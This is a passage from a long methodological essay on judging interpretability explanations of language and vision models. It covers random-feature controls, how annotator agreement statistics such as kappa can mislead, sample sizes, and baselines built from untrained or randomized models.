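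These per-feature figures assume that matches are independent, which is doubtful here because some annotators wrote detailed reasons that could match several features, while others wrote a few vague words that could match none. Suppose that 30% of the reasons were too vague to match anything. Among the rest, the match rates for sets of four would be 86% and 48%. If matches were independent within that group, the rates per feature, averaged over all reasons, would be 27% and 10%. The gap per feature would then be 17 points instead of 11.

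Near-duplicate features also make matches occur together so, as with the vague reasons, the true rate per feature is higher than the formula gives.

Unequal features have the opposite effect, though usually a smaller one. If one feature in a random set matches 30% of reasons and the other three match 1.6% each, the set still matches 33.3% of the time, but the average per feature is 8.7% instead of 9.6%. Features in the preference study were certainly unequal.

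Unless matches are assumed to be independent, the set rate of 60.4% shows only that the average real feature matched between 15% and 60% of the time. The average would be 15% if no two features ever matched the same reason, and 60% if all four always matched together. If the judge lists every matching feature, researchers can count the matches for each feature directly and don't need this calculation.

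### Random features that really fit

Some random features are true of the item by luck. Suppose that annotators accept 60% of features that truly fit and 20% of features that don't. If all of the method's features fit and none of the random ones do, the gap is 40 points. If 20% of the random features fit, annotators accept more of them:

0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28%

Contamination shrinks the gap proportionally. With 20% contamination, researchers measure 80% of the original gap, so a 40-point gap becomes 32 points.

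The method's own features may not all fit either. If a share s of the real features and a share q of the random features truly fit, then:

gap = (s − q) × (acceptance of features that fit − acceptance of features that don't)

The gap is therefore the product of how much better the method is than a random draw and how well annotators can tell a fitting feature from one that doesn't fit. A gap of 32 points could come from a perfect method and mediocre annotators, as in the example above. It could also come from a method that is right 60% of the time, with 20% contamination, and annotators who accept 90% of the features that fit and 10% of those that don't. In the first case the researchers should train their annotators better, and in the second they should improve the method.

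To tell these cases apart, researchers need positive controls and features that someone has checked against the item and found not to fit. With the acceptance rates for both, they can solve for s and q. In the second case, a 58% acceptance rate for real features lies 60% of the way from 10% to 90%, so s is 60%.

Whether to correct for contamination depends on what the gap is meant to describe. Dividing 32 points by 0.8 gives the 40-point difference between features that fit and features that don't, which describes the annotators. The uncorrected 32-point gap better describes the method's advantage over a random draw.

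### How certain is the gap?

If all the matches were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the preference study would be 27.1 points plus or minus 1.9. Movva and colleagues give a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁷⁶, but a p-value doesn't measure how large the gap is. With 5,000 pairs, a difference of 3 points would also have been significant.

The interval is probably also too narrow, because the matches aren't all independent. Some annotators in the dataset made hundreds of comparisons, and one person's reasons are likely to resemble each other. Someone who always writes about practicality contributes many matches that amount to little more than one observation. The same problem arises when several people judge the same item. If a reply plainly gives concrete steps, seven annotators who all say so haven't provided seven independent pieces of evidence for the method.

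The usual solution is a mixed-effects logistic regression. It models the log-odds of a yes (the natural logarithm of the odds) as a sum:

log-odds of yes = b₀ + b₁ × real + annotator + item

"Real" is 1 for a real feature and 0 for a random one. The annotator term, called a random intercept, is higher for people who readily say yes, and the item term is higher for items where annotators accept most descriptions. The model treats both terms as draws from normal distributions and estimates how widely each varies. The coefficient b₁ measures the gap, and exp(b₁) is the odds ratio for a given annotator and item.

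Most readers need the odds ratio converted into percentages before they can use it. Suppose it is 3.1. An annotator who accepts 33% of random features would accept about 60% of real ones, a gap of 27 points. A strict annotator who accepts 5% of random features would accept 14% of real ones, a gap of 9 points, and a lenient one who accepts 80% would accept 93%, a gap of 13 points. Because the same odds ratio can produce such different gaps, researchers should also report the average predicted gap in points.

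Treating votes as independent can change a study's conclusion. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had seven students compare 60 pairs of short stories, each with one story from a model trained to reason at length and one from a model without that training. In one set of 20 pairs, readers preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to its older GPT-4o in 60% of 140 votes. If the votes were independent, the interval would be about 52% to 68%, and the preference would be significant. With random intercepts for readers and pairs, the interval was 43% to 78%, which includes 50%.

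The analysis should account for variation among readers as well as items. The same paper checked its results by resampling, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from its data to see how much the result varies. When the researchers resampled only story pairs, 10 of 18 comparisons were significant. When they resampled only readers, 5 were, the same number as in the mixed model. Readers varied more than pairs in 12 of the 18 comparisons.

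Other studies found the opposite, that items varied more than people. In the study of question answering, the standard deviation was 0.90 for questions and 0.63 for raters, on the log-odds scale. Dinu and colleagues used a similar model for their Airbnb experiment, and even the low end of their estimate of the variation between items, 0.59, was larger than nearly every other effect in the model. They had 796 participants but only ten listings, and more participants could not have made up for the small number of listings.

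It makes sense that people vary more when they are asked which story they like, and that items vary more when there is a right answer that is easier to find on some items than on others. Asking whether a feature explains someone's choice has elements of both, so a study of features needs a good number of both annotators and items.

Mixed models can also show whether an explanation has changed people's sensitivity or only their criterion. Lamm and colleagues conclude that their fuller explanations helped people to spot wrong answers. In their model, these explanations raised the log-odds of catching a wrong answer by 0.25, but also lowered the log-odds of accepting a right one by 0.25, as would happen if they had simply made people more sceptical of every answer. The model alone therefore gives no evidence that people became better at telling right from wrong. In the raw percentages, however,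 acceptance of right answers didn't fall, so the explanations may have helped a little.

Random intercepts allow some annotators to say yes more often than others, but assume that the effect of a real feature is the same for everyone. If Ana has a gap of 60 points and Ben has one of 20, researchers should also let b₁ vary between annotators (a random slope). Otherwise the interval will be too narrow. With only a handful of annotators, the model may be unable to estimate these differences. Even with intercepts alone, six of the 18 models in the story study estimated the variation between pairs as exactly zero, more likely because there was too little data than because the pairs didn't differ.

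### How many judgements are enough?

For independent judgements, the number needed of each kind, real and random, is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [H(1 − H) + F(1 − F)] ÷ (H − F)²

This gives an 80% chance of finding a significant gap at the usual 5% level. For rates of 60.4% and 33.3%, n is about 50. If the real rate were 38.3%, a gap of 5 points, n would be about 1,440. The required number of judgements is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so a gap about a fifth as large needs about 29 times as many.

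Detecting a gap takes far fewer judgements than measuring it precisely. With 50 judgements of each kind, the confidence interval around a 27-point gap would run from about 8 to 46 points. Narrowing it to plus or minus 5 points would take about 710 judgements of each kind.

Studies need larger samples than these when each person gives several answers. If people give m answers each and any two answers from the same person have correlation ρ, researchers have to multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Suppose that separate groups judge real and random features, each annotator gives 40 answers and ρ is 0.1. The factor is 4.9, so detecting the 5-point gap takes about 7,100 judgements of each kind of feature, from 176 annotators per group instead of 36.

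The story study is a realistic example of the same calculation. Each pair got seven votes with a correlation of 0.03, which gives a factor of 1.18. With 140 votes, the smallest preference the researchers could reliably detect was about 13 points away from an even split. For a difference between two sets of 140 votes, which is closer to a real-random gap, the limit was about 18 points. These figures ignore the variation between readers, so the true limits are higher.

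If the same annotators judge both kinds of feature, the sample can be much smaller, because differences between people then matter mainly through their effect on each person's gap. If those individual gaps have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error with ten annotators is 4.7 points, no matter how many items each one judges, and with forty annotators it is half that.

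## Can annotators agree with each other and still be wrong about the explanation?

Two annotators can give identical answers about every feature and still be unable to tell real features from random ones. This happens if both rely on the same misleading cue, such as how fluent a description sounds. Two annotators who hardly agree can also accept real features much more often than random ones. This matters because many researchers treat agreement as their main evidence of quality, according to *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026), which draws on a review of 132 publications on annotation quality and interviews with ten researchers experienced in annotation projects.

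### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same answer, can be high by chance. If each annotator accepts 90% of features without reading them, both will accept 81% and both will reject 1%, so they will agree on 82%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For yes/no answers, pₑ is the product of the two annotators' yes-rates plus the product of their no-rates. *BAIT* (2026), which tests whether language models can find passages in news articles that trigger cognitive biases, describes this as the agreement two annotators would reach if each answered "at random at their own rate". Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is no better than chance, and negative when it is worse than chance. The two careless annotators above would have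 a kappa of 0.

Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, serves the same purpose and also works with more than two annotators, missing answers and rating scales.

In these formulas, "chance" agreement is only the agreement expected from how often each annotator says yes overall. Kappa corrects for that, but it doesn't account for why the annotators said yes. If both accept descriptions that sound fluent and reject clumsy ones, their answers will match on far more items than their yes-rates predict, and kappa will be high.

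Harvey and colleagues point out that annotators can agree because they misunderstand a concept in the same way or share the same flawed assumptions. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, James (2026) adds that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements and may inflate agreement. Hurried annotators who accept whatever sounds believable will tend to accept the same things.

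### Two invented studies

In the first study, two annotators judge 100 items with real features and 100 with random ones. In each group, 60 descriptions sound fluent and 40 sound clumsy, and both annotators accept exactly the fluent ones. They agree on all 200 items. Chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52, so:

κ = (1 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 1

But the annotators accept 60% of the method's features and 60% of the random ones, so the gap is 0. Without the random features, the researchers could have reported that annotators accepted 60% of the method's features with perfect agreement, and readers could not have known that the answers didn't distinguish those features from random ones.

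In the second study, each annotator accepts 60% of the real features and 33.3% of the random ones, close to the match rates in the preference study. Within each group, one annotator's answer gives no clue to the other's. They agree on 52% of the real items and 55.6% of the random ones, or 53.8% overall. Each says yes to 46.7% of all items, which makes the chance agreement 50.2%:

κ = (0.538 − 0.502) ÷ (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.07

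| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Real features accepted | 60% | 60% |
| Random features accepted | 60% | 33.3% |
| Gap | 0 points | 27 points |
| Raw agreement | 100% | 54% |
| Kappa, all items | 1 | 0.07 |
| Kappa, within each group | 1 | 0 |

The annotators' answers clearly depend on whether the feature is real, although each answer is noisy. The gap between real and random features is about 27 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17 to 36 points from 200 judgements of each kind. Many reviewers would still take a kappa of 0.07 as a sign that the annotation had failed.

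Agreement between annotators (reliability) and the ability to tell real features from random ones (discrimination) are separate quantities, so a study has to measure both. Very high discrimination guarantees high agreement. If each annotator accepts 95% of real features and 5% of random ones, any two must give the same answer on at least 90% of items. But even perfect agreement doesn't guarantee any discrimination, because annotators can give identical answers while accepting real and random features at the same rate.

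### Why good annotators may disagree

When annotators are asked about their own reasons, they may disagree and both be correct. Suppose two people prefer reply A in the example about sleep, one because it gives concrete steps and the other because it is short. Asked whether "gives concrete steps" explains their choice, the first should say yes and the second no. Harvey and colleagues note that agreement isn't necessarily meaningful when people judge by their own preferences.

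For such questions, it is more useful to know whether the same person gives the same answer some weeks later. Harvey and colleagues recommend measuring this as well as agreement between annotators, because it helps separate ambiguous items from subjective ones. If people contradict themselves, the item or the question is probably unclear. If they are consistent but differ from one another, they may have different reasons.

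Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, found consistent differences of this kind in an existing dataset. Four annotators had judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and had written an explanation each time. Kappa between pairs of annotators was only 0.31 to 0.41. One annotator chose "neutral" most often and another chose "contradiction" most often. From a single label and explanation, a classifier could tell which of the four people had written it 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it used the average of 50 from the same person, it was right 96% of the time. Much of what looks like noise on one item is evidently a person's habit. This doesn't show that all four were right, because a person can also make the same mistake habitually.

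Different thresholds for saying yes also limit the highest possible kappa. Ana and Carla, two of the invented annotators used to illustrate d′, distinguish real from random features about equally well. But with equal numbers of real and random features, Ana accepts 50% of all items and Carla 27.5%. Even if Ana accepted everything Carla accepted, their kappa would be only 0.55. *BAIT* reports a similar difference between two real annotators. One marked negativity bias in 24 of 50 articles and the other in 11, which the paper attributes to different thresholds. With those totals, kappa could not have exceeded 0.47.

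### When nearly every answer is yes

Kappa can be misleading when annotators accept almost everything, which is common in studies without random features. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) gives a clear example. It tests whether AI assistants know when to apply a remembered user preference. Each test item is a pair of situations, and the preference should guide the assistant's answer in only one of them. The annotators checked these test materials rather than explanations of a model, but the statistics work the same way.

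Two annotators independently reviewed 200 pairs. One question was whether the two situations made a properly controlled comparison. One annotator accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but kappa was 0, because the expected agreement was also 99.5%:

pₑ = 1 × 0.995 + 0 × 0.005 = 0.995

Krippendorff's alpha would also be 0. If one annotator says yes to every item, kappa is 0 however many the other rejects.

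One annotator accepted 397 of 400 situations as natural and answerable and the other accepted 394, but they rejected none of the same ones. Raw agreement was 97.75%, yet kappa was −0.010. Both annotators also judged all 400 preferences to be still valid. Kappa is undefined on that question because the formula divides zero by zero.

*Measuring agreement among several raters* notes that high raw agreement with a low kappa is sometimes called the kappa paradox. The low kappa reflects a real problem, though it doesn't show that the annotators were careless. Lu and colleagues explain that agreement on the common answer doesn't establish agreement on the exceptions. With only one rejection in 200 pairs, nobody can tell whether the annotators would have recognised the same bad pairs.

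The same applies to the dilemma labels in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, which had 98.29% acceptance and 97.23% agreement. If each annotator accepted labels at that rate, they would have agreed 96.64% of the time by chance, and kappa would be only about 0.18.

Near-universal rejection has the same effect. In *BAIT*, one annotator marked the bandwagon effect in three of the 50 articles and the other marked it in four. They agreed on 45 articles, but kappa was 0.23, and the totals imply that they marked only one article in common. A judge who rejected nearly every feature would cause the same difficulty.

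Some researchers switch to a statistic that is less sensitive to lopsided answers, such as the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which for yes/no answers is twice the raw agreement minus 1. For the 200 pairs, PABAK would be 0.99, which looks more sensible than 0. But it would also give a perfect 1 to two annotators who accepted every feature without reading it.

### How random items change kappa

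The same two annotators in the *PairPref* check also judged whether the preference should apply in each of the 400 situations. They agreed on 99.25%, slightly less than on the question about controlled comparisons, but kappa was 0.985 instead of 0. The researchers had designed one situation in each pair so that the preference did not apply, so both answers were common and the annotators could demonstrate agreement on which situations called for "no".

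Random features also give annotators something to reject. Suppose two annotators each accept 90% of real features and 10% of random ones, and err independently. The table shows how their results depend on the share of random items.

| Random items | Raw agreement | Kappa, all items | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 0 | Unknown |
| 10% | 82% | 0.39 | 80 points |
| 20% | 82% | 0.53 | 80 points |
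| 50% | 82% | 0.64 | 80 points |

The annotators behave in exactly the same way in every row. Only the mix of items changes, and kappa rises from 0 to 0.64. For two annotators with the same acceptance rates and independent mistakes, the relationship is:

κ = (share real × share random × gap²) ÷ (overall yes-rate × overall no-rate)

So a study with more random items can report a higher kappa without better annotators or better features. Random items can also lower kappa if annotators accept many of them but disagree about which ones. Suppose each annotator accepts half of the real features, with a kappa of 0.6. If the researchers add an equal number of random features and each annotator independently accepts half of those, kappa for all items falls to 0.3.

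Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, show how the mix of yes and no ratings affects kappa. Two veterinary specialists examined the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide whether the dogs were suitable for breeding. Both said yes for 52 dogs and no for one, and they disagreed on seven. Raw agreement was 88% and kappa was 0.18. The researchers then changed the data to 27 joint yeses and 26 joint noes, keeping the seven disagreements. Raw agreement was still 88%, but kappa rose to 0.77.

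They advise caution in comparing kappas from studies with different mixes of answers. The advice should be stronger for studies of features, because researchers choose the share of random items, and a kappa calculated over real and random items together depends partly on that choice. Comparing it with the kappa from a study that has a different share, or no random items, doesn't show which annotators were more reliable.

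Kappa can be high even when one answer is much more common than the other. For the dogs' right eyes, both specialists said yes to 51, both said no to six, and they disagreed on one, which gave a kappa of 0.91. But when one answer is rare, a handful of items can change kappa a lot. For the left eyes, its confidence interval ran from −0.02 to 0.38.

### When people accept human and AI explanations equally often

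In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) asked disabled people to judge explanations written by people and by an AI system. Their main result is hard to interpret because they didn't include a random arm, a condition with explanations of randomly chosen phrases.

The researchers had GPT-4o write short stories about people with various disabilities. In the first study, 110 disabled participants marked ableist sentences, explained the problem and suggested corrections. They often disagreed about which sentences were ableist. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, ranged from 0.175 to 0.396 across the seven stories. The researchers combined the participants' answers into one "human" annotation per story by having GPT-4o draft summaries and then editing them. GPT-4o also produced its own annotation.

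In the second study, more than 100 other disabled participants rated both annotations, sentence by sentence, without knowing that one came from people. Their average agreement across the marked phrases, explanations and corrections was 72.3% for both the human and the AI annotation. Asked which they preferred overall, 43.9% chose the AI annotation, 23.4% chose the human one and the rest had no preference.

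Smith and colleagues conclude that participants saw the two as equally accurate. That may be right, but participants may also have tended to agree with any well-written claim that a phrase was ableist. In the first study, each story had only 15 to 18 participants, and the human annotation included any phrase that at least two of them had marked for a similar reason. The annotation that most people later accepted therefore included some phrases that few had noticed unprompted. The explanations may have taught participants something, as several said, or merely persuaded them. In one sentence, a blind woman feels a sense of accomplishment as she smells fresh coffee, and only 33% of participants considered it ableist, which is some evidence that they did not accept every claim.

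The researchers could have added a random arm by picking phrases at random from sentences that neither annotation had marked and having GPT-4o explain in the same style why each was ableist. The closer the acceptance rate for these explanations came to 72.3%, the weaker the evidence would have been that participants recognised the marked phrases as ableist.

Testing random explanations in both styles would have been better still, because two annotations can be accepted equally often and still differ in how far they beat random explanations. Participants praised the AI annotation for being clear and consistent. If they had accepted 60% of random explanations in that style but only 30% in the wordier human style, the gaps would have been about 12 and 42 points, strongly favoring the human annotation even though both were accepted 72.3% of the time.

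### What to report

Researchers should report the acceptance rates for real and random features, the gap between them with its confidence interval, and the agreement between annotators for each type of feature. If annotators differ a lot in how readily they say yes, d′ is also useful. A kappa for all items is optional, and means little without the share of random items.

The simplest way to report agreement between two annotators is to give four counts for each group: the items both accepted, the items both rejected, the items only the first accepted, and the items only the second accepted. Readers can then calculate raw agreement, kappa, each annotator's yes-rate, and separate agreement rates for yes and no. Kowalska and colleagues calculate agreement on yes by dividing twice the number of joint yeses by that same number plus the number of disagreements, and they do the same for no using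 the joint noes. For the left eyes, agreement was 94% on yes and only 22% on no, which is much easier to understand than a kappa of 0.18.

Agreement on the random features can help show why annotators accept them. If annotators accept a third of the random features but hardly ever the same ones, they are probably guessing carelessly or following personal habits. If they mostly accept the same ones, they are responding to something about those items. The descriptions may happen to be true, or they may share a misleading cue such as a flattering tone. Researchers can tell which by asking other people whether each description is true of its item.

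Studies should also report a check on whether the answers are right alongside agreement. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether language models favour their own writing when they act as judges, reports attention checks, accuracy and agreement separately. On average, its annotators matched a more experienced team on 91% of a 210-item sample, and all three annotators of an item gave the same answer 81% of the time. The experienced team could share the annotators' mistakes, so comparing the two groups is a weaker check than using items whose correct answer the researchers know.

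The results section for the second invented study would report that annotators accepted 60% of real features and 33% of random ones, a gap of 27 points (95% confidence interval 17 to 36). It would also report that they agreed on 52% of the real items and 56% of the random ones, with a kappa of 0 in both groups. Readers could then trust the average difference between real and random features, but not either annotator's verdict on a particular feature.

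## Does beating a random feature show that the explanation is true?

Beating a random feature does not by itself show that the explanation is true. If people accept a method's features more often than random ones, the descriptions must carry some information about the items. But the property described may not have influenced the model's decision, the description may be only roughly right, and a model that has learned nothing may produce features that do just as well. Researchers need other comparisons to rule out these possibilities.

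### A property can be present without mattering

In the preference study, Movva and colleagues compared features that were active on a pair of replies with features that were inactive on it. An active feature usually describes a real difference between the two replies, and an inactive one usually doesn't. Even if annotators had no idea why they preferred a reply and just described it when asked for a reason, their reasons would have matched the active features more often. The 27-point gap therefore shows that the features were present in the text, but it is much weaker evidence that they influenced anyone's choice.

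Researchers could test influence by replacing the inactive random feature with one that is active on the same pair but doesn't predict which reply people choose. The preference study has suitable candidates, since 15 of the 22 reliably described features in the LMArena data had no significant relationship with people's choices.

Suppose that annotators accept 75% of the active features that predict choices, 65% of the active features that don't, and 20% of the inactive ones. The usual control would show a gap of 55 percentage points, but 45 of those points would come from the feature being present in the replies and only 10 from its relationship with people's choices.

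This control can make a method look worse than it is. If half of the annotators like emojis and half dislike them, emojis may decide many choices without changing how often a reply wins on average. An annotator who accepts "uses emojis" as her reason would be right, but the researchers would have counted the feature as irrelevant.

A random-feature control can also make a method look better than it is, because a feature can predict choices without influencing them. If people prefer long replies, and replies with concrete steps tend to be long, then "gives concrete steps" will predict choices that length caused. Annotators may accept that explanation more readily than a random feature such as "mentions the bedroom" just because it sounds like a better reason.

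Only an intervention can properly separate these possibilities. Researchers could rewrite reply A without the steps, keep its length and tone the same, and ask new annotators to choose. To explain a model's decision instead of a person's, they can make the same edit or change the feature's value inside the model, then check whether the output changes.

Interventions need random controls too, because almost any change inside a model will affect its output a little. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* criticises standard methods for leaving this comparison out. It studies a small network that forecasts a stock-market fund's volatility, as implied by option prices. It replaces a feature's value with another value and compares the effect with that of doing the same to random features. Because the researchers change the random features instead of showing them to people,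 the comparison directly tests a feature's influence on the output.

A description can also be right about when a feature is active but wrong about what the feature does. *SAEExplainer* tested descriptions of features at five depths of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. One test checked whether texts written to fit a description activated the feature more than unrelated texts did. In the amplification test, a judge model tried to recognise the text that the model wrote when researchers forced the feature to a high value. Between 70% and 90% of the way through the model, scores on the first test stayed above 80%, while scores on the amplification test fell to their lowest level. An annotator who only sees texts that activate the feature can't notice this problem.

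### Descriptions that are wrong but close

Random features are easy to reject because they usually concern a different subject. A wrong description of the right subject will beat them comfortably.

*SAEExplainer* reports that one feature in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. GPT-5 had described it as "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'". A sentence written to fit that description, about an analyst who checks figures and signs a report, didn't activate the feature at all, but a list of invented titles such as *The Dog Hates Mondays* activated it strongly.

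An annotator who saw only the list of titles could easily accept GPT-5's description, because "hates" is a third-person verb ending in "-s". She would probably reject a random description about soccer statistics. The researchers would then find a large gap between the real and random descriptions, even though the real one is wrong.

Vague descriptions cause the same problem. Neuronpedia's default descriptions for two other features in this model were "Technical terms related to web development and design" and "Technical terms related to databases and software development". The paper described these features much more narrowly, one as concerning the layout of web pages and the other as concerning code that fills or restructures databases. Someone who saw a page of database code might accept either of Neuronpedia's descriptions.

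The paper's check for near-synonyms suggests that this is common. In a sample of 2,000 features, 15.9% of the pairs that were least alike inside the model had default Neuronpedia descriptions among the most similar 10%. This is surprisingly bad, since descriptions unrelated to the features would have scored about 10%. One possible reason is that the least similar pairs include opposites, which often concern the same subject. The figure was 6.7% with descriptions by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7% with the paper's own.

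Researchers can make the comparison harder by choosing the random feature from those most similar to the real one, for example the ten with the closest descriptions, as long as it is inactive on the text. They can also keep the description and replace the text with a similar one that doesn't activate the feature.

For preference data, a third control may be the most demanding. Researchers give a language model the two replies and the annotator's choice, but no features, and ask it to guess her reason. If she accepts these guesses as often as the method's features, the method has found nothing that a sensible guess would have missed. Unlike a random feature, each guess fits its pair of replies, so she can't reject it just for being off-topic.

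The two-text test in *SAEExplainer* used similar texts, one that activated the feature strongly and one that did not activate it at all. The three annotators' average scores were as follows.

| Source of the description | Correct out of 50 |
|---|---|
| *SAEExplainer* | 43.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.67 |
| GPT-5 | 37.33 |
| Activation Oracles | 31.67 |
| Neuronpedia's default | 31.00 |
| Guessing | 25 |

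If the second text had been about something unrelated, even vague descriptions would probably have led to the right answer most of the time, and the methods would have been hard to tell apart. The automated tests give some support for this. For one layer of the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, Neuronpedia's default descriptions passed the comparison with unrelated texts for 67% of features. But when a language model wrote sentences to fit the same descriptions, only 38% of those sentences activated the feature to at least half its recorded maximum.

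The differences between the better methods are uncertain. The paper's descriptions beat Claude's by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 14 if we treat the 150 judgements for each method as independent. They beat Neuronpedia's default descriptions by 25 points, with an interval from 16 to 35 under the same assumption, which is convincing even if the judgements were somewhat related. The task's difficulty depends on how similar the texts were to each other, which the paper doesn't measure, so a score of 43.67 isn't comparable with a score from a study whose texts were more or less similar to each other than these.

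### When people see only the strongest examples

In a popular test, people see only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. A wrong description of the neuron can pass this test, even though a random description would usually fail.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* illustrates this with six images (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that responds to pets. The neuron is active on the dogs and the cat. The paper scores four possible descriptions of the neuron in three ways.

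| Description | Active images that fit the description | Fitting images that are active | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Recall is the share of images activating the neuron that fit the description, and precision is the share of images fitting the description that activate the neuron. Overlap is the number of images that do both, divided by the number that do at least one. People who see only active images measure recall, which is perfect for both "pet" and "animal". A random description such as "vehicle" would score zero on the same images, so "animal" would beat it by 100 percentage points, the same margin as the correct answer, "pet".

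This test can also miss descriptions that are too narrow. Suppose the neuron responds to both dogs and cats, but more strongly to dogs. If the researchers showed only the strongest examples, every image would be a dog, and "dog" would get a perfect score. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from only the strongest examples tended to be too narrow in this way.

The paper tested how 18 scoring methods responded to deliberate errors. The researchers randomly removed half of the labels for the correct concept to mimic a description that is too specific, and separately added labels to mimic one that is too general. A useful score should fall in both cases. Only five methods passed both checks: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, the overlap measure in the table, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and AUPRC (which summarises precision at different levels of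 recall).

Scores based on a mixture of strongly activating inputs and random ones were among those that failed. Random-feature controls that shuffle features among items have a similar effect, because people judge the same description on an item the method picked it for and on an unrelated one. A random image is unlikely to show a bear, so it will rarely reveal that "animal" is too general. Researchers who use shuffled features therefore also need some near misses.

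### Judging a description across all inputs

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a description fits a neuron across a whole set of images. The measure is the correlation between the neuron's activity and people's judgements of whether each image fits the description. A habit of saying yes can't make a description look good on this measure, because someone who says yes equally often whatever the neuron does will produce a correlation of about zero.

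Having three people rate every image for one description would cost about $600, and the planned study would have cost $108,000. The researchers reduced the total to $720, or about $4 per description, by changing which images they showed people and how they combined the answers.

Most concepts are rare, so a small random sample of images may not contain a single lizard. The researchers instead sampled mainly images likely to affect the correlation, often ones on which the neuron was very active and SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, detected the concept. They then weighted each answer to correct for its image's higher or lower chance of being sampled. This method was about as accurate as uniform sampling but used roughly a thirtieth of the images.

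The second problem was that raters made mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues had nine people on Mechanical Turk label 300 images for each of five neurons with clear concepts, such as lizards, and about 13% of the answers were wrong. For rare concepts, false yeses can far outnumber correct ones. If 100 of 10,000 images contain a lizard and one person rates each image, a 13% error rate will produce about 87 correct yeses and 1,287 false ones.

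Asking three people and taking the majority answer isn't always enough. If only 1% of images contain the concept and each person is wrong 13% of the time, an image with two yeses and one no has only a 6% chance of containing it. Three yeses raise the chance to 75%. One study used Bayes' rule to calculate these probabilities, with SigLIP's estimate as one possible starting probability, and needed about a fifth as many ratings for the same accuracy.

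If mistakes are equally likely in both directions, this error rate means that people will accept a plainly irrelevant description about 13% of the time, even for a concept as clear as a lizard. They should accept random features for chatbot replies at least as often, because it is harder to judge whether a reply is practical than whether an image contains a lizard.

The full study compared descriptions of neurons in two vision models. Linear Explanations, which describes a neuron as a weighted combination such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", produced the best descriptions overall. That result may not hold for language models, but the study's design could be applied to them. In a preference study, annotators would judge each description on pairs where the feature is strongly active, weakly active and inactive, instead of only on the pairs where it is strongest.

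### Good descriptions of an untrained model

Even a description that is accurate for all inputs may reveal little about what a model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using language models from the Pythia family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

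The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the normal models and on three kinds of random model. In the first, all the parameters were random, with the same average and spread as the trained ones. The second was the same but kept the trained embeddings, the numbers that represent each word or piece of a word when it enters the model. The third was the model before any training. As a further control, they gave every occurrence of a word a new random embedding in the trained model, which made the input meaningless.

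Llama 3.1 70B described a sample of 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether the marked words in a text had activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the scores for meaningless input were close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained one.

Even an untrained model can have features that people can describe, because much of the structure is already in the text. An untrained model still tends to represent the same word in a similar way each time, so an autoencoder can learn a feature that responds only to "serendipitous". "The word 'serendipitous'" would be a correct description of that feature. People would accept the description when they saw the word and reject it otherwise, so it would easily beat a random feature, even though the model had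 not learned the concept.

Heap and colleagues found evidence that features of this kind explain the result. In the random models, each feature responded mostly to one word or a few. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which would be expected if they represented more abstract ideas. The usual interpretability score didn't reflect this difference.

The result doesn't apply to every model. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which these scores clearly separated trained from random single-layer language models. They also cite work in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. They suggest that chess is different because useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, aren't necessarily rare, whereas a particular concept in language usually is.

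### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but randomized part of the autoencoder. An autoencoder's encoder determines which features are active, and its decoder rebuilds the original activations by adding up a fixed direction for each active feature. In two versions, the researchers froze either the encoder or the decoder at random starting values and trained the rest. In a third, called soft-frozen, the decoder's directions could change but had to stay fairly close to their random starting values.

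The researchers compared these versions on three tests besides interpretability. The first measured how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activations. The second, probing, measured how well a single feature could identify a concept such as a profession. The third, causal editing, measured whether changing features could alter one fact without altering others. For example, an edit might change the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan but leave French as its answer for the language Parisians speak. The table shows results for one autoencoder design on a middle layer of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

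| Version | Rebuilding | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

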